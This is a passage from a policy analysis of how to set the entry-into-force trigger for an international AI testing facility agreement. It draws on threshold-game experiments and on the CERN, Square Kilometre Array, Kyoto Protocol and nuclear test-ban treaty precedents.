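Schelling's participants are identical. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed that small differences between people can greatly change what a group does. In his best-known example, a crowd of 100 contains one person who will riot alone, another who will riot once one person has started, a third who needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up rioting. If the person who needs one other rioter is replaced by someone who needs two, the first person riots alone. The crowds' average willingness to riot is so similar that an observer who knew only that could not have told them apart.

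With members-only access, each of the twelve states needs six others before it will join, so none moves first and no cascade starts without a trigger. When thresholds differ, the trigger can be low. In Granovetter's second crowd, a trigger of three would be enough, because the person who will act alone and the two who need two companions could all commit safely, and the other 97 would then follow one after another. *Interdependent Security* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2004) gives a general account of the smallest coalition that can tip everyone else in this way.

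A drafter cannot look up each state's threshold. Governments may not know their own until the finance ministry has seen a budget, and those that do know have reasons to exaggerate how many partners they need.

### Triggers as money-back guarantees

A trigger protects a signatory much as a money-back guarantee protects a donor. In 1984, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal analysed such guarantees in a game where each player gives a fixed sum or nothing, and the project goes ahead if enough players give. Without refunds, a player may hold back for fear of losing the money or in the hope that others will pay. With refunds, a player no longer risks losing the money but may still hold back in the hope that others will pay. Only a threshold that requires every player to give removes that hope as well, since the project then cannot go ahead if anyone holds back.

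Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman reached a more hopeful result in 1989. In their model, people can give any amount and get their money back if the total falls short. Under fairly demanding assumptions about how people reason, the group funds the project whenever it is worth more than it costs. But everyone has to know what the project is worth to everyone else, and ministries negotiating over shares of a budget have strong reason to hide what it is worth to them.

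Groups in laboratory experiments reach their threshold less reliably than these models suggest. A trigger makes signing safer, but people can still doubt that the others will sign. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008) reviewed earlier threshold experiments in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions* and found typical success rates of 50 to 70 percent, with outliers of 26 and 83 percent. McEvoy and Stranlund cite two 1980s experiments with groups of seven in which a refund made no significant difference to contributions. *Voting on Thresholds for Public Goods* (2009) reports that coordination often failed in a game played only once, and that thresholds imposed from outside were "ineffective at best and often counter-productive". This was true for several threshold levels and refund rates.

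### The chance of reaching the trigger

States also fail to sign for reasons that have nothing to do with strategy. A government may fall, or a ministry may miss the deadline. Suppose all twelve states want to sign, but each has an independent 10 percent chance of failing to do so. The chance that all twelve sign is

0.9¹² = 0.282, or 28 percent.

A trigger of ten also allows for one or two failures. There are 12 ways for one state to fail and 66 ways for two, so the chance is

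0.9¹² + 12 × 0.1 × 0.9¹¹ + 66 × 0.1² × 0.9¹⁰ = 0.282 + 0.377 + 0.230 = 0.889, or 89 percent.

Adding the terms for three, four and five failures in the same way gives the chance for a trigger of seven.

| Trigger | Chance if each state has a 10% risk of failing | Chance if each state has a 30% risk of failing |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 28% | 1% |
| 10 | 89% | 25% |
| 9 | 97% | 49% |
| 7 | over 99% | 88% |

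The calculation assumes that each government's failure to sign is independent of the others, but a recession, or pressure from a large country outside the group, could stop several at once. In the extreme case where either all twelve sign or none do, every trigger has the same 90 percent chance of being met. Linked failures therefore make a high trigger less risky than it appears in the table, and a low one less safe. The calculation also assumes that all twelve want to sign, which is plausible if only members get access. But if the results are public and the trigger is seven, five of the twelve would rather not sign.

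### Experiments with minimum membership

McEvoy and Stranlund tested how the number of members required and the advantage of free riding affect whether a coalition forms. Students played 13 rounds in groups of ten, which changed every round. Each student chose whether to join the coalition and could see how many others had joined or refused. If enough joined, the members contributed automatically; otherwise, everyone earned 8 experimental dollars, worth 80 US cents. Each of the four versions of the experiment produced 52 group results.

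| | Free riders earn 7 more than members | Free riders earn 15 more than members |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 must join | 96% of groups succeeded | 75% |
| 6 of 10 must join | 87% | 62% |

Players who cared only about money would have succeeded every time, because a pivotal player always earns more by joining. McEvoy and Stranlund argue that some people would rather give up a small gain than watch others collect a large one for free. The table fits that explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it appears because the top-left and bottom-right results came from an earlier experiment at the University of Massachusetts, and the other two from Appalachian State University. Any comparison that changes only one condition therefore also compares students at two universities.

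The version with 62 percent success closely resembles the example of twelve states with public results. In that version, 6 of 10 had to join, members gained 3 and free riders gained 18. In the example, 7 of 12 have to join, members gain €2.9 million and free riders gain €20 million. This similarity should worry a drafter who expects the arithmetic to persuade states to join.

In the 2011 experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, 72 students in groups of six first voted on the minimum number of members and then decided whether to join. In half the groups, every contribution added to the public good. These groups chose a minimum of six in 72 percent of rounds, and all six joined in 95 percent of those rounds.

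In the other half, only the first three contributions had any value, so a minimum of three was the efficient choice. Groups chose it in only 49 percent of rounds, and when they did, it failed more than half the time. Of the 31 failures, 18 happened because a pivotal player who had voted for the minimum of three then refused to join. Many players preferred a minimum of six, even though it wasted three contributions. A member earned 13.5 either way, but with six members there were no free riders.

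Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013), in *Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods*, compared a rule requiring everyone to participate with weaker rules. They found that the weaker rules did not increase the number of groups that formed an institution, even though these rules required fewer participants, and concluded that unanimity works best.

These experiments seem to contradict the probability table, which gives a trigger of twelve only a 28 percent chance, but the difference comes from why participants refuse. In the 2008 experiment by McEvoy and colleagues, groups of ten that needed all ten members succeeded 88.5 percent of the time. If the players had acted independently, each would have failed to join about 1.2 percent of the time, and a group of twelve such players would succeed 86 percent of the time. A student in a laboratory has little reason to refuse except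 to free-ride, and a unanimity rule removes that reason. A state can refuse for reasons that no membership rule will change, such as the collapse of its coalition government.

Unanimity therefore suits a small group of governments that have already secured their budgets. With a dozen governments at different stages, a trigger somewhat above the critical mass seems better. It also stops any one government from demanding concessions by refusing to join.

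Groups can negotiate how much each member must contribute as well as how many members are needed. In an experiment that Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm published in 2010, coalitions did considerably better when each member could propose a minimum contribution and all had to give at least the lowest amount proposed. More people joined, and members gave more.

### Experiments with tipping

In *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good* (2015), Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg let groups choose between something like public results and something like members-only access. They recruited 300 students in Magdeburg and put them in groups of five. In the first game, contributing cost 5 tokens and gave every player 2. Each player ended the round with 10 tokens if all five contributed and 5 if nobody did. But, as with published test results, a player always earned more by not contributing.

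In the second game, players who did not contribute received nothing from the others' contributions. This made it a tipping game, in which players do better by contributing once enough others contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg ran two versions. In one, full cooperation again gave everyone 10 tokens. In the other, contributors paid 2 extra tokens, so full cooperation gave everyone 8. For an AI facility, those 2 tokens could represent the expense of controlling access, or the benefit lost by keeping useful findings from non-members.

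Each group voted four times on which game to play and played five rounds after each vote. When the tipping game offered 10 tokens, 11 of 20 groups chose it immediately and the other nine switched at the next vote. When it offered only 8, all 20 groups began with the public game, and ten never left it. Contributions in that game fell from 62 percent in the first round to 5 percent in the last. Every group that voted for the tipping game eventually reached full contributions. The groups that stayed with the public game had done slightly better in it than the groups that left, which encouraged them to keep trying.

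Voting helped because it showed the students what the others intended. In another 20 groups, everyone had to play both games before the first vote. Five of these groups failed to coordinate in the tipping game and never voted for it afterwards. The game had no trigger, so students lost money if they contributed and too few others did. A refund would have removed that loss and might have helped some of the five groups.

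Barrett and Dannenberg see the same pattern in the rules against oil pollution from ships. Governments spent more than fifty years trying to limit discharges directly, but discharges were hard to monitor. In the 1970s they switched to requiring a safer tanker design. Ports could turn away tankers without it, so shipowners wanted the new design once enough ports insisted on it. Requiring the design was more expensive than limiting discharges would have been in theory, but nearly every tanker now complies.

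This suggests that an AI facility with public results could also offer something for members only, such as computing time or early access to findings. The evidence for combining public and members-only benefits is mixed. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) tested a similar link between a public good and trade. Theory predicted a coordination game at best, and in the laboratory the link could help or hurt, depending partly on how much players gained from trade. Computing time probably wouldn't persuade a government that already has plenty of it to join.

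### Where real states differ from the models

The twelve states are the same size, but the states in a real group won't be. Suppose one state values the facility at €100 million, the other eleven still value it at €20 million each, and members pay in proportion to these values. The large state and two small ones would then be enough, with the large state paying €85.7 million and the small ones €17.1 million each. Without the large state, the agreement would still need seven small ones.

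A trigger of seven signatures would therefore be needlessly high if the large state signed. Schelling suggested a partial fix for his own model, counting a participant with twice the weight as a coalition of two. Here the large state would count as five, and the critical mass would again be seven, measured in units of €20 million of value rather than signatures. This works only if a state's contribution to the budget roughly matches what it gets from the facility.

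States can also change the terms after a trigger fails. Suppose the agreement requires all twelve states and only eleven sign. The eleven would probably amend the text, because they would still gain €9.1 million each by going ahead. The twelfth state can foresee this, so if the project's results are public, it refuses to sign and gets €20 million for free instead of the €10 million it would have gained as a member. The same reasoning applies to triggers of eleven, ten, nine and eight. At seven, the threat to abandon the project becomes credible, because six states would only break even and have no reason to rescue it.

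If states can renegotiate without difficulty and everyone expects them to, a high trigger cannot prevent free riding. In practice, a new round of talks might take a year and lose some signatories, which makes the threat that the agreement will fail if a state holds out more credible. Non-binding agreements are especially vulnerable to renegotiation because they are designed to be easy to change. Renegotiation does much less harm if only members get access, because a state that held out still gets nothing until it joins.

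Broken promises are probably the most serious difference, since most of the models assume that members will pay. In the 2008 experiment, McEvoy and colleagues let members break their promise after the group had formed. The organisers audited each member with 80 percent probability and imposed a fine of 6 experimental dollars on those who had not contributed. The expected fine was therefore 4.8, more than the 4 a member could gain by breaking the promise. Even so, 32 percent of members did not contribute. Groups that needed six of ten members formed in 54 percent of rounds, and the members who kept their promise earned 7.67 on average, slightly less than the 8 they would have received without an agreement.

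Requiring all ten members to take part raised average contributions from 2.5 to 6.3 per group, because many more groups formed. The share of members who kept their promise rose only from 68 to 71 percent. A non-binding agreement between states would have no fines, but governments have reputations to protect, unlike the anonymous students in the experiment.

Suppose the same thing happened to the twelve states, with each signatory paying with an independent probability of 70 percent and the payers sharing the whole bill. They need at least six payers to break even. Seven signatories would have a 33 percent chance of that, nine would have 73 percent and twelve would have 96 percent. With the earlier 10 percent risk that a state fails to sign, raising the trigger from seven to nine lowers the chance of starting only from over 99 percent to 97 percent. Requiring two more signatures therefore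 protects against nonpayment with little added risk that the agreement never starts, at least where all twelve want to join.

A trigger also operates only once. A state whose signature was needed to bring the agreement into force may find a year later that the facility would survive without it. The agreement could be written to lapse whenever membership falls below the trigger, but then a single departure could close a working laboratory.

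### When AI developers would join

A testing facility needs the companies that build the models as well as the governments that pay. A simple model published in 2026 considers a developer that can join a regime and follow its rules, join and secretly break them, or stay out. Joining is worth V, following the rules costs C, and a sanction costs F. An honest developer still faces a small probability of a mistaken sanction, p_honest. It joins if

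V − C − p_honest × F > 0.

The value of joining, V, rises with coverage, the share of the relevant frontier AI capacity that is inside the regime and credibly verified. In the model's example, V is 0.8 multiplied by coverage, C is 0.20, F is 1.46 and the risk of a mistaken sanction is 6 percent. The critical mass is (0.20 + 0.06 × 1.46) / 0.8, or 36 percent coverage. These inputs are invented, so the 36 percent figure can't be applied to real companies.

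The model is more useful for showing that getting developers to join and getting them to follow the rules can require opposite things. With no sanctions at all, the critical mass falls to 25 percent, so a voluntary regime is easier to start. But a developer that joins will still cheat unless

(p_cheat − p_honest) × F > G + C − H,

where p_cheat is the probability of a sanction for cheating, G is the extra gain from cheating and H is the cost of hiding it. With p_cheat at 50 percent, G at 0.35 and H at 0.10, the sanction has to exceed 1.02. A voluntary regime's strongest sanction is usually expulsion, which costs a developer at most the value of membership. At the example's 60 percent coverage, that is 0.48. Expulsion would deter cheating only if the regime were practically certain to catch it.

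The model covers one decision by one developer and assumes that each increase in coverage adds the same value. But a few companies hold much of the frontier capacity, so one of them joining or leaving could move coverage across the threshold. The absence of Google and Meta from the Paris Call is therefore better evidence about critical mass than its ten signatures.

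## Setting the trigger and naming core signatories

Under Article XVIII of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the agreement would take effect once seven states had ratified it, including Switzerland as the host, and their assessed contributions came to at least 75 percent of the total. Twelve states signed. By September 1954 seven had ratified, including Switzerland, but their contributions came to only about 45 percent. According to CERN, the Convention came into force on 29 September, when France and West Germany deposited their ratifications in Paris. France's share was about 24 percent and West Germany's about 18, so both were needed.

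CERN would have started with less than half of its funding if its founders had counted only ratifications. Drafters of an AI agreement must also choose what to count, and states that contribute very little can nominally meet almost any condition.

### What a trigger can count

Signatures are the easiest to count. Requiring many of them guarantees broad political support, which helps a testing facility that needs many governments to accept its methods. But fifteen governments can sign while each hopes another will pay. Drafters also need a rule for regional organisations, because the European Union and its 27 members could supply 28 signatures even if all the money came from the EU's own budget. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, the EU's ratification was not counted on top of its members' ratifications.

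A trigger based on budget shares is closer to what a facility needs. CERN's treaty included an annexed scale of percentages, so a state that ratified added its percentage to the total and owed that share of the budget from then on. A non-binding agreement can use the same kind of scale, but signing it doesn't oblige a state to pay. A minister's signature could add a state's 20 percent share to the total even if the finance ministry hadn't agreed to any funding.

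Drafters can count pledges instead, but some pledges are worth much less than they seem. A pledge may depend on a vote in parliament, be spread over ten years when the bills are due in two, or consist of old computers at a generous valuation. The Square Kilometre Array is a radio telescope in Australia and South Africa with its headquarters in Britain. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention Establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory* (2023) requires the observatory and a host country to agree on how to value the host's infrastructure, and the governing council must approve the method. The value normally counts towards a later phase of the telescope, not the first one. An AI agreement could go further and count only cash due in the first two years.

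Shares of world GDP come from public statistics, so no government can inflate its share with a vague promise. But they measure what the signatories could afford, and a group with a quarter of the world economy may have pledged nothing. The agreement would also have to specify the year and the method, since India's share more than doubles if economists adjust for local prices instead of using market exchange rates.

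A trigger based on a share of the world's AI computing capacity would mostly count chips that companies own, which a government's signature does not make available to anyone. It would also give one country control over whether the agreement takes effect. On Epoch AI's figures for October 2025, the United States had about 78 percent of the combined capacity of the G7 and China, so any threshold above about 22 percent of that total would have required its signature. Counting only the computing time that members offer to the facility avoids both problems.

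Requiring the host's signature does not ensure that the hosting arrangements are settled. CERN and the SKA both needed their hosts to ratify, but each organisation had to negotiate its hosting agreements after it was established. A telescope project can probably tolerate that order, but an AI facility that opened without a grid connection or permission to import its chips would be paying staff before they could do their work. A better condition would be a signed hosting agreement that covers the building, the electricity and the hardware.

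### How a budget share becomes a veto

In the earlier example of twelve states and a €120 million facility, suppose instead that three large states would each pay 20 percent, or €24 million, and nine small ones would split the other 40 percent, at about €5.3 million each. The facility is still worth €240 million a year to the twelve together, and each state's share of that value matches its share of the bill. If some states stay out, the members divide the whole bill in proportion to their shares. Any group with more than half of the shares therefore gains.

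A trigger of nine signatures would be dangerous here because the nine small states, with 40 percent of the shares, could meet it by themselves. Each would then pay €13.3 million for something worth €10.7 million to it.

With a trigger of 75 percent of the budget, the group can do without any one large state but not without two:

20 + 20 + 40 = 80 percent, which is enough.

20 + 40 = 60 percent, which is not.

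With a trigger of 85 percent, the first sum also falls short, so each large state has a veto. A state has a veto whenever its share is bigger than the gap between the trigger and 100 percent. That gap is 25 points with a 75 percent trigger and 15 points with an 85 percent trigger.

The small states matter more than they appear to in these sums. If one large state refuses to sign under the 75 percent trigger, the other two need eight of the nine small states to join them, because seven would bring the total to only 71 percent.

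Naming a core signatory gives that state a veto whatever its share. The effect on the chance of starting depends on whether the state already had one. Suppose again that all twelve want to sign, but each has an independent 10 percent risk of failing to do so. With the 75 percent trigger, all three large states sign with a probability of 0.729, and enough small ones then almost certainly join them. Exactly two large states sign with a probability of 0.243, and the chance that at least eight small ones also sign is 0.775. The total is

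0.729 + 0.243 × 0.775 = 0.917, or 92 percent.

| Trigger | Smallest groups that can start | States with a veto | Chance of starting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of budget | 3 large and 4 small, or 2 large and 8 small | None | 92% |
| 75%, one large state named | The same, with the named state included | The named state | 85% |
| 75%, one small state named | The same, with the named state included | The named state | 83% |
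| 75%, all three large states named | 3 large and 4 small | The three large states | 73% |
| 85% of budget | 3 large and 6 small | The three large states | 72% |

Naming a small state as a core signatory reduces the chance that the agreement takes effect slightly more than naming a large one does, because the group could usually have reached the trigger without the small state's money. With the trigger at 85 percent, naming a large state doesn't change the chance.

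A veto also lets a state ask for more. Suppose one large state refuses to sign after the other eleven have signed. Under the 75 percent trigger, the eleven go ahead and pay €120 million a year between them instead of €96 million, so the refusal costs them €24 million a year. Under the 85 percent trigger, they lose a facility worth €192 million a year to them, for which they would have paid €96 million, so the refusal costs them €96 million a year. They would presumably offer the large state much more to sign under the 85 percent trigger, unless they could easily rewrite it.

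With the lower trigger, the agreement could take effect when pledges cover only 75 percent of the budget, leaving €30 million without a source. The agreement therefore has to specify whether members would then raise their payments by a third or build something smaller.

### How Russia gained a veto over Kyoto

If one state refuses to join, several others can gain a veto, even under a trigger that initially gave nobody one. Under the 75 percent trigger, if one large state publicly refuses, the remaining eleven hold 80 percent. Either of the other two large states can then prevent the agreement from taking effect, as can any two small states acting together.

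Something very similar happened to the Kyoto Protocol, under which industrial countries accepted limits on their greenhouse gas emissions. It needed 55 ratifications, including enough industrial countries to account for 55 percent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had 36.1 percent of those emissions, Russia 17.4 percent and Japan 8.5 percent. Not even the United States had a veto at the outset, since the others had 63.9 percent. After Washington rejected the protocol in 2001, the sum without Russia was

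100 − 36.1 − 17.4 = 46.5 percent.

If Japan had stayed out instead of Russia, the total would have been 55.4 percent, just enough. If Australia, with 2.1 percent, had also stayed out, Japan could have blocked the protocol, as Russia could. Japan ratified in 2002, so the decision was then Russia's.

By early 2004 the number of ratifications had passed 120, more than twice what the protocol needed, but the emissions share was still 11 points short, according to *Russia agonizes over Kyoto Protocol*. In December 2003 a senior Kremlin aide announced that Russia could not ratify the protocol as it stood, but an official from the economics ministry soon replied that the country was moving towards ratification.

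On 21 May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. It dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, and Russia promised to move ahead on Kyoto, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). President Putin told reporters that the EU's flexibility "could not but have helped Moscow's positive attitude" to ratification, but he would not guarantee the result, according to Business Recorder's *Russia gets EU deal on WTO, backs Kyoto* (2004). The lower house of Russia's parliament voted for ratification that October. Environmental Defense's *Russian Duma Votes for Ratification of Kyoto Protocol* (2004) noted that the protocol would now take effect without the United States. The protocol took effect in February 2005.

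It's hard to tell how much the veto helped Russia, because the trade talks had been going on for six years and the EU had its own reasons to want Russia in the WTO. Still, Putin's remark is unusually direct evidence that Russia linked the veto to the talks. A drafter can guard against this kind of leverage by working out which states have a veto at the start, then repeating the calculation with each large state removed in turn.

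Kyoto's negotiators fixed the emissions figures in a table, using what countries had reported by the day they adopted the protocol, so nobody could later dispute the denominator. But the table had no figure for Ukraine, which had accepted a target, so its ratification added nothing toward the 55 percent emissions threshold. A trigger based on GDP or computing capacity would need a similar fixed table, with an entry for every state that might sign.

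### Naming hosts at the SKA

The SKA convention could enter into force only after Australia, South Africa, Britain and two other signatories had ratified it. Governments began signing it on 12 March 2019. The Netherlands ratified it that July, followed in 2020 by South Africa in May, Australia in September and Italy on 30 November, according to the UK government's status list and *Convention establishing the Square Kilometre Array Observatory*, an entry in Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database. CSIRO's *UK ratifies SKA Convention* (2020) reports that Portugal had also ratified it by the time Britain did so on 16 December. The convention entered into force 30 days later, on 15 January 2021.

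A plain count of five would therefore have brought the agreement into force at most 16 days earlier. Naming the hosts caused little delay, presumably because they wanted the project more than anyone else did. They stood to gain telescopes or a headquarters, and a host that held out for concessions would have risked its own project.

The SKA's trigger did not cover funding. The council had to approve the first schedule of contributions unanimously, at its first meeting or soon after, so a member with no veto over the agreement's entry into force could still block the schedule.

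### Naming 44 states in the test ban treaty

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. Under Article XIV (Centre for International Law, *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, 1996), it enters into force 180 days after all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it. The treaty opened for signature in September 1996 and is still not in force. The UN disarmament office's *History of the Treaty* lists 35 of the 44 as having ratified. The other nine are China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, so progress toward a trigger can be reversed.

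The negotiators named states because a ban on testing would achieve little if the countries able to test stayed outside it. At the time, eight countries were thought to have that ability. These were the five recognised nuclear powers, India, Israel and Pakistan. ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes how Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted on including all eight. Naming only those eight would have singled out India, Israel and Pakistan, so delegations looked for a longer list that included them. Britain proposed the 37 countries that were to supply the main monitoring stations or laboratories, but India responded by withdrawing its stations from the monitoring network. The chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, then used a list of disarmament conference members with nuclear power or research reactors, from which India could not remove itself.

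This disguise gave 36 more states a veto. Six of today's nine holdouts come from the original eight, but Egypt, Iran and North Korea are on the list only because they had reactors and a seat at the conference. North Korea has tested weapons since, so a new list would include it anyway. Egypt has not, and it uses its position to press other demands. At the 2025 conference on the treaty's entry into force, it called entry into force unworkable unless states also dealt with universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and disarmament by the nuclear powers, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. The same criteria put Bangladesh on the list, and its delegate complained in 1996 that, for one of the world's poorest countries, ratification came down to "budgetary arithmetic".

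India objected that the test ban's provision was unprecedented and put pressure on its sovereign choice. Ramaker replied that every state was still free to decide whether to sign and ratify, and the negotiating committee's report added that the article placed no legal obligation on states outside the treaty. India still refused to sign. For an AI agreement, the safest core signatories are states that contribute something the facility needs and that would lose the facility if they refused to join. The SKA's hosts fit that description, unlike India in the case of the test ban.

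### Two AI proposals

Two proposals for AI agreements make opposite choices about who must join first. Both would be binding and would restrict AI development rather than create a shared facility.

One plan is for middle powers to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It would take effect once signatories represent at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and services with outsiders and impose heavier penalties on those who continued dangerous research. The threshold is meant to be high enough to put real pressure on a superpower but low enough to reach without a superpower joining. Members would not have to confront anyone until they had some collective influence.

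GDP is a sensible measure for that plan because it relies mainly on trade for pressure. Less obviously, the population condition would put India in a strong bargaining position, though without a formal veto. The European Union and Japan together have a little over 20 percent of world GDP at market rates but only about 7 percent of the population. India would add roughly 18 percentage points of population, enough to meet the condition. Without India or China, the group would also need something like Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Mexico.

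In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft an agreement built around the United States and China, which would be the first members of an executive council that could add others later. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement would gain perhaps a couple of years. They concede that the political will does not exist and suggest working up to the agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures.

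In a separate defence of the plan, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that it could work without every country as long as the coalition controls the supply of chips. Taiwan and the Netherlands are therefore almost as important as the two superpowers, because TSMC manufactures most AI chips in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs.

The disagreement is about whether outside pressure can bring in the leading developers' governments. A restriction fails if one capable country ignores it, so both plans must eventually deal with the United States and China. A shared facility, like Schelling's lighthouse, is still useful to its members when others stay away. Neither plan's threshold helps much in setting a trigger for such a facility, because 20 percent of world GDP measures trade pressure and has no particular connection with the cost of a laboratory.

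The plan for middle powers also shows why a trigger should not count signatories by category. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that scholars still disagree on which countries are middle powers, so a trigger of "ten middle powers" would need a list of eligible countries. Ministries would spend months arguing over that list.

### Whether to name the United States and China

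A shared compute facility for universities probably needs American chips, and therefore the US government's consent to export them, but it does not need either country as a member. Drafters can make the export licence, or delivery of the first machines, part of the trigger. The agreement then depends on US export approval without giving the US government a vote on the other terms.

A testing facility is a harder case because it needs access to models, and most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A company can grant access even if its government does not join the agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026, although the US government did not. A trigger could require access agreements with a certain number of developers. A company could technically satisfy that condition by offering the same interface that any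 customer can buy, so the condition should specify what testers get, such as models before release and enough computing time to test them properly.

Access from companies alone has limits. A company can withdraw it, and its government might forbid it on security grounds. If testers find something alarming in an unreleased model, only the developer or its home government can stop the release. The facility could warn its members, who could then restrict the model in their own markets, which is valuable but much weaker than stopping the release.

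These are reasons to want the United States and China as members, but they don't justify making the other states wait for them. Both countries have more AI computing capacity than any likely group of partners and can test models themselves, so they would lose less than the others if the facility never opened. Such a state can ask for a lot in return for joining, as Russia did over Kyoto, or leave the matter unresolved for decades, as has happened with the test ban.

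Starting without them may also make them more likely to join eventually. One practitioner cited in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* expects "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments gradually turn into shared assessments, common standards and market expectations. That is a forecast, and there would be little convergence if the main developers ignored the facility's tests. But a facility that is already running can at least show outsiders what they would be joining.

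An agreement whose main purpose is to decide jointly which models are safe to release would resemble the test ban more than CERN, and its drafters would have good reason to name the governments that can enforce the decision.

### Deadlines and lower second thresholds

A trigger protects a government only if the government eventually learns whether the others have met it. Until then, a large state in the example has to keep €24 million available, and a finance minister will not do that indefinitely. CERN's founders gave states six months to sign, from 1 July to 31 December 1953, but set no deadline for ratification. An AI agreement could set one deadline for meeting the whole trigger, with every pledge lapsing if states miss it.

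The test ban treaty has no such date. If the 44 have not all ratified after three years, the states that have ratified can hold a conference on how to speed up ratification. The conference can adopt measures only by consensus and cannot waive the condition. Delegates were already calling it a "handwringing conference" in 1996 or early 1997. States held the fourteenth in September 2025, and a draft declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) expressed regret that there had been no tangible progress with the missing nuclear powers since the thirteenth. The date of the first conference was also disputed, because the text refers to three years after "the date of the anniversary" of the opening for signature, which British lawyers read as four years after the opening.

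The negotiators had better fallbacks available. Australia suggested that the states that had ratified could meet two years after signature and decide whether to start among themselves. In June 1996 Ramaker proposed that 75 ratifications would be enough after five years, and that the treaty would then start automatically unless a ratifying state asked for a conference. If one did, two-thirds of the ratifying states could still bring it into force, and any state that disagreed could delay its own membership until all the originally required states had joined. More than 170 states have now ratified, so Ramaker's rule would very likely have brought the treaty into force long ago.

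ACRONYM judges the formula ingenious and potentially workable, but says it came too late and was too complicated. Britain and Russia rejected it outright, and both joined China in opposing any waiver. States that want a veto over when an agreement takes effect will oppose a rule that removes it, so the draft has to include the fallback before any state is promised a veto.

The twelve states could set a trigger threshold that drops on a known date. It might be 85 percent of the budget for the first year and 75 percent for the next six months, after which the agreement lapses. Each large state can block the start during the first year, but it knows that the others may go ahead without it later, so its veto only lets it delay the agreement. With the same 10 percent risk for each state, lowering the threshold raises the chance of starting from 72 to 92 percent.

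The schedule has a weakness if the facility's results will be public. A large state that would rather not pay can wait out the first year and hope that the other eleven meet the lower threshold. If only members get access, that state gains only some bargaining power by waiting. In either case, the threshold shouldn't fall as far as 60 percent. At that level, one large state and all nine small ones could start the facility, and the small states would lose from the arrangement if the large one stopped paying.

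Some decisions cannot be scheduled in advance, so the agreement should name who may make them. The obvious choice is the states that have already made firm pledges, perhaps by a two-thirds majority, with any state that disagrees free to withdraw its pledge. GBIF's board exercised similar discretion in 2006. Requiring every signatory's consent would give a veto to any government that had signed and done nothing else.

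### Starting before the trigger is met

States can also begin some of the work while they wait. The signatories of the test ban treaty, for example, set up a preparatory commission two months after it opened for signature, and the commission's secretariat began work in Vienna in March 1997. By the end of 2025 it had certified 293 of the 321 planned monitoring stations, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). One of the newest is in China, which has not ratified the treaty. The commission cannot send inspectors to investigate a suspected explosion until the treaty is in force.

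This has kept the project useful for almost thirty years, but it has also made the missing ratifications easier to tolerate. All signatories can use the monitoring data now, including those holding up the treaty. The holdouts probably would not have ratified without this access either, since their reasons concern their weapons and rivals. Other members might have lost patience first. In 1996 Japan warned that it would not pay to maintain the commission if the treaty's start were unreasonably delayed.

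CERN also used a provisional organisation, under an agreement of February 1952 that governments had to extend the following year because the permanent treaty was not ready. The provisional council ceased to exist when the Convention came into force, and the new council did not meet until 7 October. In the interim, Edoardo Amaldi, the provisional organisation's secretary-general, was the sole owner of all its assets for a few days.

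A single state can also start taking part in an agreement before it has fully joined. The British list marks Spain's entry for the SKA convention "PA", apparently for provisional application, beside 30 June 2023, 13 months before Spain completed its accession. CERN gave late ratifiers a limited form of early participation, letting them attend council meetings until the end of 1954 but vote only if they had paid.

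Under a non-binding agreement, no legal barrier stops a provisional start from becoming a full one. If the early work grows into a working laboratory, the states that moved first end up funding it as a small group, which the trigger was meant to prevent. The agreement should therefore list what states may do before the trigger is met. Hiring planning staff, choosing a site and talking with developers cost little and make later pledges more credible, but a five-year lease or an order for chips should wait.

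### Who certifies that states have met the trigger

In most treaties, the depositary announces when the agreement takes effect. CERN's depositary was the head of UNESCO, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's is the UN Secretary-General. The SKA chose the British government, although Britain also hosted the project's headquarters and was the last state whose ratification was needed. This double role did no harm because the depositary only had to confirm five dated ratifications from the right states, which required no interpretation.

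Counting pledges requires more judgement. Someone has to decide whether 10,000 hours on a university computer are worth €2 million, or whether a conditional promise counts. A host that expects jobs and construction contracts has a reason to decide generously, so it should not decide alone. The drafters can remove most of the judgement by fixing each state's percentage in an annex, as CERN did, and accepting only pledges in a standard form. For the judgements that remain, an auditor from outside the host country could certify the total, and any state that had pledged could have 30 days to object.

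The agreement should also leave some time between the announcement that its trigger has been met and the day it takes effect. The SKA allowed 30 days after the last necessary ratification, Kyoto 90 and the test ban 180. CERN's founders allowed none, and as a result its assets ended up with Amaldi. An AI facility would need at least enough time to convene its members, collect the first payments and transfer any contracts the host had signed on their behalf.

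## Setting terms for joining later and for leaving

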